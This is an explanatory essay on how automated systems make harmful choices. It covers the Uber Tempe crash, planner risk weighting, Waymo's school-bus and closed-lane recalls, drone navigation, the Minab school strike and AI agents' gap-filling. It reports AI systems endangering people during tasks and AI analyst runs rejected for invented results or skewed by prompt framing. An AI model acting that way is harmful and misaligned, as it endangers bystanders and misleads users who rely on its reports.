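### Uber's crash in Tempe

In the fatal crash of an Uber test car on 18 March 2018, the software had such a history and discarded it. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator supervising from behind the wheel. It hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The table shows what the tracker did, as reconstructed in the *Vehicle Automation Report* of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such crashes.

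| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
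| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate a speed from a single position. When a classification lasted long enough for it to calculate one, it predicted that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there would. It did not account for the possibility that she was crossing on foot, because the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

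The earlier positions were measurements that stayed valid even after the "car" turned out to be a bicycle, and they showed an object moving steadily sideways towards the autonomous car's lane. There is some logic in restarting the tracking when the label changes, since cars and bicycles move differently, but doing so ignores those measurements.

In normal operation, the software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² per second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. From 45 miles per hour, about 20 metres per second, the car would travel 26 metres in that time and another 16 or 17 before it stopped. It therefore had to start braking about 42 metres away, which is 2.1 seconds at that speed. The lidar, a laser sensor, had been following her since 5.2 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction within about the next three seconds would have allowed an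 ordinary stop.

When the software finally placed her in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her within those limits. It treated this as an emergency and began "action suppression", a one-second delay in which it held back braking, checked the hazard again and gave the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the software would still not brake hard just to soften a collision it could not prevent. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

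Uber had reason to worry about needless hard braking, which could well cause more rear-end crashes. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. But the delay applied in every emergency, however probable the hazard was. Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than a needless emergency stop, so under the threshold formula, the car should brake even when a real hazard is fairly unlikely.

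By a rough calculation, braking at the normal limits without the delay would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 miles per hour to between 30 and 35. Letting the braking force build up four times as fast, a change Uber made after the crash, would have reduced it to between 20 and 25, at which pedestrians are much more likely to survive. Avoiding the crash would have required a better prediction or an attentive operator.

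The operator spent long stretches of the trip looking down towards her mobile phone. She looked up about a second before impact and took hold of the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names her distraction as the probable cause and concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also finds Uber at fault for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The software did not alert her when it began its one-second action suppression, although she was the main safeguard during that second.

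Human supervision could have worked in Tempe because the operator could see the road through the windscreen and didn't depend on the tracker. The software's errors about vehicles and bicycles would not have affected her view of a woman crossing the road, whereas the officers who approved names from Lavender had only a voice and the score. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, which removed another check that did not rely on the tracker.

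By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing on public roads, it had changed most of this. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber had also dropped action suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften a crash, and left the Volvo systems on. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that the software would have recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. It also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. The lack of extra false alarms is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. The crash had happened on a faster road, which leaves much less time to be sure what an object is.

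Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, which removes the risk of a distracted operator but also the chance that an operator would look up in time. In an emergency that lasts a second or two, the car's response depends on choices its engineers made long before the trip, including how long the software stores a person's past positions and how much certainty it requires before braking.

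## Navigation and who bears the risk of a route

After a driverless car predicts where everyone around it is going, software called a planner chooses the car's path. The planner generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, scores each one and picks the one with the best score, then repeats the process a moment later. No one approves these choices, including the passenger, who only decided to book the ride.

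### How a planner scores a path

The cost is typically a weighted sum:

cost = w_time × delay + w_comfort × harsh braking and swerving + w_rules × rule violations + w_risk × collision risk.

Every planner has to weight risk against delay, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. A high weight on delay makes the car overtake sooner and leave smaller gaps. Designers must also choose whose risk to count. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that makes this choice explicit.

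They define a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes that person's speed, and the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a closing speed of 30 km/h, and she and her bicycle together weigh 90 kg, her speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. A planner that protects only the car's passengers would therefore put little weight on keeping away from her.

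The risk cost of a path is

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

- J_B is the average risk of all the road users involved.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- J_M is the worst harm anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely, raised to an adjustable power.
- J_R is a discount on the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

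In a hypothetical example, a car approaches a cyclist from behind on a road with a concrete barrier on the other side. It can stay behind her, pass close to her or pass close to the barrier. Risks are in serious injuries per ten million passes, w_B is 1, and the last two terms are omitted.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Delay cost | Total if w_E = 0.2 | Total if w_E = 0 |
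|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Pass close to the barrier | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

With w_E at 0.2, the car passes close to the barrier. If an engineer sets w_E to zero, the car passes close to the cyclist instead, which raises her risk from 4 to 8 and cuts the passenger's from 6 to 1. Their combined risk falls from 10 to 9, so a company that tracks only the total would record an improvement. If the engineer halved the penalty for delay, the car would stay behind the cyclist, each of them would face a risk of 1, and the passenger would arrive later.

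Geisslinger and colleagues also set a maximum acceptable risk, which the car may exceed only when it has no valid alternative. A limit of 5 per person would rule out both ways of passing in the example. They don't propose values for this limit or the weights, which they think should come from a social consensus.

The responsibility discount is the term most open to dispute. It might have given less weight to the risk to the woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe, because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The discount is meant to stop people from stepping in front of cars that they know will brake, but Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

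They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights and no responsibility term. Compared with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk, it lowered the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and left the car's highest risks about the same. In the simulated crashes, however, other road users suffered about as much harm under both planners. The paper attributes this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

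Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A driver with the car in her blind spot can't react to it, so the same manoeuvre is riskier for her. They ran 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. When their planner counted both points of view, the estimated risk to each of the other road users fell by 8 to 22%, while the risk to the car rose by 7 to 9%. A planner that counted only the others' points of view produced the most risk overall. In both studies the other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. Real cyclists brake and swerve, so the percentages may not hold on real streets, though the trade-off probably does.

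### Everyday driving

Much of the debate about the ethics of driverless cars has concerned crash dilemmas, in which a car's programming determines who is killed. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that ordinary situations matter more. His examples include approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility and turning left across oncoming traffic. Less is at stake each time, but these situations occur constantly. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that a company has to decide how to handle them for all its cars at once, while human drivers decide case by case.

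Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, argued in 2016 that automated driving should be treated as risk management. Every speed a vehicle travels at and every distance it keeps from another road user puts somebody at some risk, even when no crash is imminent.

Suppose a parked van hides part of a crosswalk and a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of the car. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop in about 10 metres from 20 miles per hour. From 30 miles per hour it needs almost 20 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 23 miles per hour. Driving the last 50 metres at the lower speed adds about two seconds to the trip. Nobody steps out in nearly all cases, and the two seconds are wasted, so a planner needs some rule for how many wasted seconds one avoided injury is worth.

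Crash dilemmas usually assume that the deaths are certain. They are arguably useful for isolating principles, such as whether passengers come first, but a principle for certain deaths doesn't determine how much delay to accept to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of injury.

### Overtaking a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 academics and 6 people working in industry, about a case of this kind. They first asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, then showed a video in which a car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The car may not cross the solid double yellow lines into the opposite lane, which is empty, and no safe passing zone is in sight. Each minute behind the cyclist delays the passenger by another 30 seconds.

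The answers to the first part produced thirteen categories of reasons, including legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local norms. In the overtaking case, the experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law. The resulting framework lets a car break a rule, within limits, when following it strictly would undermine something more important and breaking it is justified.

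This flexibility makes w_rules hard to set. Some of the experts wanted cars to follow traffic law because it gives a clear standard when the ethics are uncertain. Others stressed that overly cautious cars disrupt traffic, and one noted that insisting on zero risk could mean not moving at all. A fixed penalty for crossing a yellow line can't limit crossings to cases where the cyclist also benefits. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, therefore proposes an extra layer, alongside the ordinary planner, that evaluates candidate paths against the reasons of the people involved, though someone still has to decide how to combine those reasons.

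The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts and referrals. It can show which considerations experts recognise, but not how the public would rank them. No one represented the cyclist's perspective, although seven of the experts work in the Netherlands and presumably cycle themselves.

### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had trouble with two routine priorities, the first of which concerned school buses. Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no known problem until August 2025, when a software release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in the way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025),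 which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. No collisions resulted.

Making way for a bus is courteous, and an engineer checking only that feature would have had little reason to think about children crossing the road. Waymo changed the priority in November 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix failed, because most of the violations it is examining came after the change.

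The second problem was on freeways. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. This wording leaves it unclear how much each fault contributed. The update changed both the weighting and the detection, and made the cars slow down near suspected construction. It also allowed remote staff to help more after a car had entered a zone, when workers there would already be at risk.

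Waymo resumed freeway driving in late June. Its cars entered closed lanes in eleven more incidents between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Another car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, citing the danger to construction workers (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. It was still working on a remedy in late November, so the autumn incidents may have had a different cause from those in May.

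Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents. That is weak reassurance, because the same record is statistically compatible with a collision risk of up to about one in four per incident. No passenger had agreed to enter a closed lane, and the workers had no say.

### The argument from aggregate safety

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That is a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. The data cover 271 million miles, and the reductions were larger for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes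 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

Most of Waymo's navigation choices are harmless. On an empty road, changing lanes now or ten seconds later affects nobody. Total injuries are the right measure when the choice is between Waymo's cars and human drivers, since the people outside the car appear to gain even more than average. Keeping such cars off city streets until everyone agreed on how to weight risks to different people would probably injure more cyclists than any plausible error in the weights.

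The argument is much weaker when the choice is between two settings of the same car. Suppose human drivers would seriously injure 100 passengers and 100 cyclists over some distance. One setting reduces this to 10 passengers and 25 cyclists, and another to 20 passengers and 17 cyclists. Total serious injuries fall by 82.5% with the first setting and 81.5% with the second, but the first injures eight more cyclists. With totals this close, it seems fair to favour the cyclists, who get nothing from the ride.

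An average can also obscure the risk to a small group. Cars drive few of their miles beside road crews or stopped school buses, so a serious fault there could persist without much effect on the overall crash rate. California's regulator was right to treat the closed lanes as a separate problem.

### Navigation in weapons

People near a military target do not share in a general benefit such as safer streets. Yet navigation gets little scrutiny in military uses too. Ekelhof's analysis of targeting leaves it out, and some weapons rules exempt it.

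A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area and then dives into a target. An operator might approve an attack on a truck parked at the edge of a market. If the drone approaches over open fields, a failure on the way in harms nobody, but it may have to pass an anti-aircraft gun. It is more likely to arrive if it flies over the market, but a failure there could kill shoppers. A planner that minimises only the chance of losing the drone will send it over the market.

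Loitering can help or harm the shoppers, depending on whether the drone needs a fresh approval before it dives. Twenty minutes of circling may give them time to go home, but more shoppers may also arrive after the operator has given approval.

In final guidance, the drone locks on to the truck and steers itself the rest of the way. If it locks on from one kilometre and flies at 30 metres per second, it arrives 33 seconds later, and somebody walking towards the truck covers about 50 metres in that time. An operator with a working video link can see her and abort, but if jamming has cut the link, the operator's last chance to abort came before she was near the truck. Locking on from three kilometres makes the drone harder to jam but lengthens the final flight to 100 seconds. Designers also choose whether a drone that loses its link continues or breaks off, and where it comes down if it breaks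 off.

The operator still has a great deal of control, since she chooses whether to attack and what to attack. She could keep more by approving a direction of approach and an expiry time along with the target. These limits would prevent some attacks from succeeding, and a commander under fire might reasonably refuse them.

If the truck drives into the market during those 33 seconds, the drone will follow it there, whereas an artillery shell would land where the crew aimed it, at the place the truck has left. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, and a guided weapon will usually land closer to its target.

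## Database lookups and the Minab school strike

The missile that hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 probably landed where US forces had aimed it. The building was on the American target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated intelligence data, which described the site as part of a naval base. Looking up a site in a database is a very routine subtask, but every later step of the strike relied on the result.

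The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials talking to journalists. The officials largely agree about how the record came to be wrong, but disagree about how much AI had to do with the strike.

### The school and the dead

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., and staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school phoned parents to fetch their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who told him their own father was on the way. About ten minutes after he left, he heard the explosions. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, which the school shared with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

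Reported death tolls vary. On 11 March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) reported at least 165 deaths in NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175. A senators' letter of 13 July, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), also gives a toll of at least 175, including about 120 children.

The Iranian death tolls are inconsistent. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Cohen cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults killed, a total of 182. The Associated Press gives 168 as state media's figure for everyone killed, so somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

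Airwars probably has the most reliable count, because its researchers identified the victims one by one. They have named 157 victims, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 members of staff, and put the total between 157 and 168. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a similar toll of 156, including 120 children.

### How the school stayed in the database as a naval facility

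The school building once belonged to the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating them to 2013–2016. Google Earth images show a play area as early as 2017, and by 2026 the school had its own website. It isn't clear when lessons began, and officials told The New York Times (2026) that the building had not always been a school. Still, anyone who re-examined the site after 2017 would have had good reason to doubt the naval label.

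In 2019 an American analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. But the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. A US official gave the Associated Press much the same account, saying that one analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier and the people developing targets never found out. This step is among the better supported because two news organisations reported it. A link between the two systems, or a message from the analyst to whoever maintained the database entry, might have prevented the strike.

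The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on entries made by hand. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency is replacing MIDB with an automated system called MARS, but the transition is years behind schedule. Outdated data was a well-known problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. GAO's report *Defense Intelligence* lists technical and operational risks to the MARS project. Finishing MARS on time would have helped only if it had picked up the 2019 note or newer pictures, since an automated system can also copy a wrong label.

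An up-to-date "no-strike list" might have caught the mistake. The Pentagon keeps these lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. Target developers look for military sites and had already found one here, but someone compiling a no-strike list would have looked for schools in Minab and had a decent chance of finding one with a website.

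### Warnings, vetting and approval

Commanders may have known that their records were old. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, cites a CNN report that senior officials received messages about the target list before the war, warning that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two of CNN's three sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

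All of this comes from three anonymous people who spoke to one broadcaster, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. If they are right, heeding the warnings would very probably have saved the school, because re-vetting would have meant looking again at a site with a dividing wall, a separate entrance and a playground.

American doctrine also includes an optional check, called "target vetting", on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it used target vetting.

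Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can send the target for further review by software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether anyone did so before the Minab strike.

The pictures the military used were reportedly seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall was at least three years old and the play area at least two, so the pictures should have shown both. But a reviewer who already believes a building is a naval facility may see only a naval facility with an extra wall and a yard. Albergotti's sources think reviewers had little reason for doubt without an older picture for comparison. Another remedy would be to show a reviewer the picture without the label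 and ask what the building is, much as the dioxin researchers tried to do with their slides.

A commander then approved the target. None of these accounts includes the commander's name or how long the approval took. Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

### An old record looks like a new one

A database lookup returns an answer to every query, whereas a filter discards cases and a ranking delays them. The answer "naval facility" looks the same whether somebody checked it last week or in 2012.

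The share of wrong records can be estimated from their age. Suppose a fraction r of military sites passes into civilian use each year. After t years without a check, the share of records that are wrong is

1 − (1 − r)^t.

If r is 0.2%, about 1.4% of seven-year-old records and 3.9% of twenty-year-old records are wrong. A list of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old records would then include about 14 civilian sites.

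If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a record with a current picture and search for the address online, checking all 1,000 takes about 167 hours. Fourteen people could do it in one 12-hour day. They would find one civilian site for every 12 hours of work, assuming the check always succeeds. The true value of r is unknown, and finding it would require the same kind of checks that people had neglected. Even if r were ten times smaller, each civilian site would take only about 120 hours of work to find.

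Setting the age at which a record must be checked is therefore a value judgment. A military that sets no limit saves ten minutes of an analyst's time but accepts a small chance of bombing a civilian site. Probably no one in the US military would defend that tradeoff, and probably no one made it deliberately. It resulted from a database without expiry dates and a shortage of people to maintain it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the work.

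Stale records also create false agreement. Staff use the same entry to describe the target, choose the aim point and estimate civilian harm. A file might contain four documents that identify the building as naval, but if they all rely on one entry, they provide no more evidence than that entry alone. An estimate of civilian harm based on that entry would presumably be low, because nobody expects a hundred children in a naval facility.

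### People, records or AI?

Early reports mostly cleared the software. Officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the error, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They said the compound was probably on a list the US had built up over decades, whereas the military's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets.

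In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after a misidentification. The US military made such mistakes before it used AI on the scale it did in the Iran war.

Later reports give AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report that cited officials familiar with the Pentagon's findings. The officials described outdated intelligence and a wrong classification, but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. O'Connor also mentions press reports of over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir, which supplies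 the Maven software, maintains there is no evidence its product was at fault.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. The school would have come off the list if its record had been correct, whatever software the staff were using. The label would still have been wrong without any AI, so the mistake required the stale record but not AI. This is the strongest point in favour of Albergotti's sources.

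But those sources spoke in March, a month before the investigators handed in their first version, and their argument leaves out the pace of the campaign. Albergotti writes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. US forces used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With slower tools, planners might have had a shorter list for the first day, and the building in Minab might not have been on it, or it might have been near the top as part of a naval base close to the Strait of Hormuz. Outsiders can't settle this without the investigation.

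Accounts also differ on what the software did. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes such models as having a more modest role, scanning and summarising documents. If Claude or Maven suggested this building, it presumably took the naval label from the database, as a human planner would have.

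Palantir's denial may well be accurate, since software can work as intended and still pass on a wrong label. "Over-reliance" is a criticism of the people using the software, not of the software itself. Everyone involved has a stake in where the blame falls, because blaming the records protects the company and blaming the software may protect commanders. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted by O'Connor, sees a risk regardless of who is right, because a design flaw can have outsized effects when machines do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

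### What the approving commander could have caught

Whichever account is right, the commander would have seen the building identified as a lawful target belonging to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Reading the file more carefully would not have revealed a school, and neither would adding more approvers who relied on the same database.

The officer in the invented hospital case was in a similar position, except that she had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. In the Minab case, senior commanders did have a reason if CNN's sources are right, because they had been warned that the intelligence on the list was years old. Even without knowing that this building was a school, they could have held back every building with an old record until somebody had looked at it again.

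US forces would have had plenty of time to check whether the building was naval and, if it was, strike it later. Missiles and officers can leave a base within hours, and an attacker can surprise the enemy only once, but the building would have stayed where it was. By July, according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper was telling Washington that US forces had mostly run out of targets in Iran.

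The approval step could therefore have prevented the strike, but only if the commander had used it to question how the staff had produced the list. Commanders who approve targets one at a time have little occasion to do that. For each file, they consider whether the building is worth striking and what harm the strike would do, but the age of the database affects every file equally.

### The inquiry and the changes to targeting

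After a strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two were complete within a week and pointed to US responsibility, according to Cohen. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by someone from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. That investigator submitted a report in April. Central Command has held it since, and the official said the delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years.

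This also matters for later strikes, because the same database supplied other targets. Sources told Cohen that Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, while commanders were still attacking Iran and could have used it. After a 2021 strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

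The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for Minab. President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us," while Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The findings remained unpublished on 26 November. More recently, *‘They never came home’* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported that families and survivors testified at a first civil court hearing in Tehran. On 6 December, Press TV's *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) reported public reactions to the filing of a lawsuit.

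Central Command has changed its targeting process without waiting for publication. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. Palantir now emphasises civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

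Using AI for this is sensible because software can search the web for every address on a list of thousands, which no staff would do by hand. A search would probably have turned up this school. Shabibi's finding that early Maven did not reduce civilian harm in Somalia is only weak evidence against the new features, because the military was then using the software mainly to find targets. Central Command now has some tools for preventing such harm, though Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for them and so don't get them.

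Two weaknesses remain. Maven cannot correct the official database, so a label that Maven flags as doubtful stays in place for anyone who looks up the site another way. A flag is also only a warning, and commanders reportedly had warnings in February.

Suppose the new check examines a list of 1,000 targets, 14 of them civilian. It flags 90% of the civilian sites and mistakenly flags 5% of the military ones. That produces about 62 flags, 13 of them correct. A commander in a hurry will soon notice that four out of five flags are false alarms, and may start approving flagged targets without investigating them. The check is much safer if a flagged target automatically comes off the list until an analyst has cleared it. At an hour each, reviewing 62 flags would take five or six people one long day.

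## What AI agents assume, choose and summarise for their users

Staff at Minab relied on a record that was wrong. An AI agent can give its user a wrong answer even if it reads every record correctly, because people leave things out of their instructions and the agent has to fill the gaps.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher planning a school trip to an aquarium. She asks an agent what tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults, mentioning the ages because she expects a discount for children. The agent finds a price. She checks that its steps match the aquarium's website and that the total fits her budget, then tells it to buy the tickets. At the entrance she has to pay a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. If 12 of them live out of state and each of their tickets costs $10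 more, the surcharge is $120.

The price was correct for one reading of her question. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call such a result task-valid because it satisfies everything the user wrote. A user-valid result also fits what the user knows and wants but didn't write. If the price depended on five yes-or-no facts that she left out, such as whether the visit falls on a weekday, there would be 2^5 = 32 ways to answer her that all fit what she wrote. She could hardly have listed these facts in advance, because she didn't know the aquarium's price list, which was why she used the agent.

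Unlike the commander at Minab, the teacher already knew the missing fact, which was where her pupils lived, but nothing about the price gave her a reason to think about it.

### One answer or several

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people think of the alternatives themselves. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics and asked them to consider two research questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and how the size of fights between capuchin monkeys affects the odds of winning. The researchers had nine defensible analyses for each question, with results that ranged from negative to positive.

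Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and several for the other. The single analysis always had the lowest or the highest of the nine results. The participants who saw several got either all nine or just the lowest, the median and the highest. They gave their best estimate before and after, and the researchers calculated how far they had moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (displayed result − initial estimate).

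Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 5 has a weight of 0.5. Showing several analyses lowered the weight on extreme results by 0.28, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.41. A person who would have moved halfway towards an extreme result would move only about a fifth of the way. Final estimates were also closer to the median of the nine analyses.

Few participants came up with alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, six of the 48 named a specific different model or control variable, and ten wanted to change one but didn't say which. Seeing several analyses took them about 138 extra seconds and more mental effort. Nine analyses helped only slightly more than three, if at all.

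The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of a single answer, since a typical agent's result would more often lie near the middle. It also favours the remedy of showing several analyses, because people can only move towards the median if the display includes it. However, people who saw several analyses gave hardly wider ranges of plausible values than people who saw one. Many seem to have swapped an extreme answer for a moderate one without concluding that the data left the question open. One participant reported choosing the analysis that best matched their own beliefs.

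### Same data, different conclusions

Scientists knew about this problem long before AI agents. In a well-known project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents, using the referee data and two other datasets. They told every agent which hypothesis to test and which quantity to estimate, but the agents still had to choose how to clean the data, which control variables to include and how to calculate the uncertainty.

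Of 4,946 runs with four models, 3,303 passed an AI auditor's check for invalid methods and invented results. Even among these runs, estimates of the link between watching more television news and holding policy views closer to one's declared ideology ranged from negative to positive. Bertran and colleagues traced the spread to ordinary choices, such as how many control variables to include and how to combine survey years.

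The wording of the request also affected the results. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, and others were encouraged to look for supporting results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral wording. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

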